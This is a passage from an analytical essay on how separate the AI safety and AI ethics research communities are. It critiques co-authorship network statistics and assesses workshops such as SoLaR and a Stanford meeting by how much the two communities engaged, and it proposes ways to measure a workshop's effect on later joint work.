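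But researchers can write more alike without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves suspect that AI writing tools have recently made scientific prose more uniform. Both fields also turned to studying language models in these years, which would make their abstracts more similar even if neither field had read the other's work.

The choice of papers limits what the comparison can show about joint work. Collective Constitutional AI qualified for both collections, because Anthropic researchers helped write it and it appeared at FAccT. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed duplicates, so they probably counted it on only one side. They also found it unclear how "sociotechnical AI safety" differs from existing safety work, so they excluded that framing, which the organizers of the Stanford workshop had proposed as common ground for the two communities.

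### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by its keywords:

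score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 means a paper is purely about safety, and a score of 0 means it is purely about ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between. The researchers scored authors in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined members of the same community, and Roytburg and Miller concluded that these collaborators worked exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

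Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors as ethics or safety authors, so the word "exclusively" cannot be right. About one co-authorship link in six joins an ethics author to a safety author, but someone who has written only ethics papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only safety papers, because that paper would have to be both. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

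Their other figures point the same way. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay inside the community. For every 100 links that cross, this implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The total comes out exactly with two groups, which leaves no room for a third group of mixed authors.

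The method can also miss the collaborations it is meant to detect. Suppose a fairness researcher has written one paper with three ethics keywords, then writes another with an alignment researcher that has five safety keywords. Pooling the two papers gives the fairness researcher a score of 5/8, closer to safety than to ethics. If Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors to the nearer side, the link between the two researchers would count as a link within safety. The prize-winning SoLaR paper on low-resource languages would probably count as pure safety too. Its abstract uses "AI safety" and "red-teaming", which are on the safety list, but describes the unfairness as "linguistic inequality", which is not on the ethics list.

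The divide between the two communities is probably real. If they are about equal in size, random pairing would put only about half of the links within a community, and the small share of mixed papers also suggests separation. But 83.1% is not a reliable measure of how wide the divide is.

Roytburg and Miller also examined how much the links between the two communities depend on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors and 88.1% through the top 5%. (The abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field write many papers with many co-authors.

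They argue that the bridge is fragile because the share carried by the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. It also falls to zero in both randomized comparison networks.

Their figures on reachability are more informative. Co-authors are one step apart, people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. The table gives the share of pairs who are connected within a given number of steps.

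| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of mixed pairs (one ethics researcher and one safety researcher) are connected. The figure would be 21.5% if the community labels were assigned at random, so there is some separation. But ethics researchers are so loosely connected among themselves that, within five steps, one is slightly more likely to reach a random safety researcher than another random ethics researcher. By seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for the two communities is no longer statistically significant.

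Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of data into one network, so their results cannot show whether the communities grew closer after SoLaR began. They left out non-archival workshop papers, and the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. A collaboration that started at a poster in December 2024 would hardly have had time to appear in their data.

### Coexistence or engagement

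Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of how far the two communities worked together, because people can write a paper together without discussing what divides their fields, or argue usefully without writing anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the divide, which can also be used to assess the workshops.

In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the differences, for example by asking everyone to concentrate on the technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, they share a venue but talk past each other. In critical bridging, they set out what they disagree about and look for work they can do together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and that compromise sometimes shields companies from criticism.

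Signs that the two communities merely coexist are parallel tracks with no exchange between them, panels where each side states its priorities and avoids the hard questions, and projects that divide the work so neatly that nobody asks how the parts interact. Signs of bridging are formats that bring disagreement into the open, problems defined to show where safety and ethics risks interact, and joint products such as standards or evaluations. A balanced list of speakers is therefore not enough to show that a workshop bridged the two communities. Participants must also have had to respond to the other community, or the two communities must have defined a problem or produced something together.

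The 2022 workshop on machine learning safety comes closest to disengagement, since its description left out fairness, which one of its organizers had included in 2019. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "disengagement" to mean a deliberate refusal, and there is no evidence of one here.

For most of a day at SoLaR, the two communities shared a programme without working together. In 2023 the audience could hear Raji on harms to real people and Zou on automated attacks, but neither speaker had to respond to the other. That year's panel had no announced question. Each of the separate reviewer pools could receive work from both communities, so the pools did not necessarily keep them apart. Whether reviewers took unfamiliar papers seriously is unknown, because the reviews are not public.

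SoLaR did better in its 2024 panel and in some of its accepted papers. The panel gave Bengio and Mitchell an hour together to discuss a question on which they had already disagreed in public. The format let them respond to each other, but without a transcript nobody can check whether they did. Some of the accepted papers defined a problem that both communities shared, most clearly the paper on low-resource languages.

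The Stanford workshop has the best record of engagement between the two communities. Every speaker faced a named discussant, and the public report records concessions by Rismani and by Gabriel and Marchal. These concessions were small, but there is no public record of any at SoLaR. However, attendance at the Stanford workshop was by invitation only, and people who accept an invitation to hear criticism may have been the easiest to bring together.

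Among the workshops built around one problem, the one on technical AI governance looks most like coexistence, because its participants could divide the work. Kasirzadeh's criticism of pluralism at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop is closer to bridging. The Evaluating Evaluations workshop led to joint institutional work, but only a year later, when the EvalEval coalition held its event with the UK AI Security Institute.

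Roytburg and Miller would go further than any of these organizers. They recommend workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and that use mixed panels of reviewers. Requiring joint papers would guarantee some contact, but probably few of the papers SoLaR accepted in 2023 would have qualified, and the rule could produce token co-authors. A milder version would reserve a few talks for mixed teams and leave the posters open to everyone.

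### What would show the effect of a workshop

Even clear engagement between the two communities at a workshop would not show that it led to joint work afterwards. People who choose to attend SoLaR are probably more open to the other community than their colleagues are, so they might have worked together anyway. The two fields were also becoming more similar for other reasons, so a simple comparison of attendees before and after would overstate the workshop's effect.

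A better design would track a comparison group as well. Let A₀ and A₁ be the share of attendees' new co-authors who come from the other community, before and after the workshop, and let B₀ and B₁ be the same for similar people who did not attend. Then

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Suppose that the share rises from 8% to 13% among attendees and from 8% to 11% among the others. The workshop's effect would be 2 percentage points, and the other 3 would reflect the general trend. The estimate depends on the comparison group. Authors whose papers SoLaR narrowly rejected would be a good one, because they wanted to take part and wrote papers of similar quality. SoLaR took submissions through OpenReview, so the organizers should have the names and scores. Some rejected authors will have attended anyway, which would make the estimated effect too small.

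Citations would show influence that never leads to a joint paper. Researchers could check whether alignment researchers who attended the workshops cited more work from FAccT and AIES in the following two years, and whether fairness researchers who attended cited more safety work. They would have to read the citing sentences, since some papers cite work to criticise it. Data on repeat attendance is easier to collect but less informative, because someone may return every year to see friends from their own field.

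### A check of SoLaR's author lists

NeurIPS's published programmes for 2023 and 2024 allow a small check of repeat participation and new co-authorship. The method was to list the people who wrote the 60 papers in 2023, about 300 in all, look for their names on the 71 papers of 2024, and then look for pairs of returning authors who shared a paper in 2024 but not in 2023.

Eighteen people returned, or about 6%. They include four pairs who had already written together for the first workshop, such as Kanishk Gandhi and Noah Goodman. Five pairs were new, and they come from only three papers:

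- Abhay Sheshadri, Phillip Guo and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (three pairs) worked on a training method that makes models more robust against persistent harmful behaviour.
- Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr worked on attacks against machine unlearning.
- Joe Benton and Tony Wang worked on image jailbreaks that failed to transfer between models.

All three papers are about safety. Swanand Kadhe, Zekun Wu and Adriano Koshiyama had written on fairness or stereotypes in 2023, but none of them co-wrote a paper in 2024 with any of the other fifteen returning authors. The new pairs of co-authors did not necessarily meet at SoLaR. Rando, for example, was a doctoral student in Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich.

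The check could easily miss collaborations. Matching names can confuse two people or miss someone whose name appears in different spellings, and being an author doesn't prove attendance. Organizers, speakers and people who only came to listen are not on the lists of papers. Only nine months passed between the first workshop and the next deadline, and a new team might well publish elsewhere. Jan Kulveit had a paper at SoLaR in 2023, which Krueger helped organize, and the two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with others in 2025. That was a collaboration within AI safety too, and there is no evidence that it began at the workshop.
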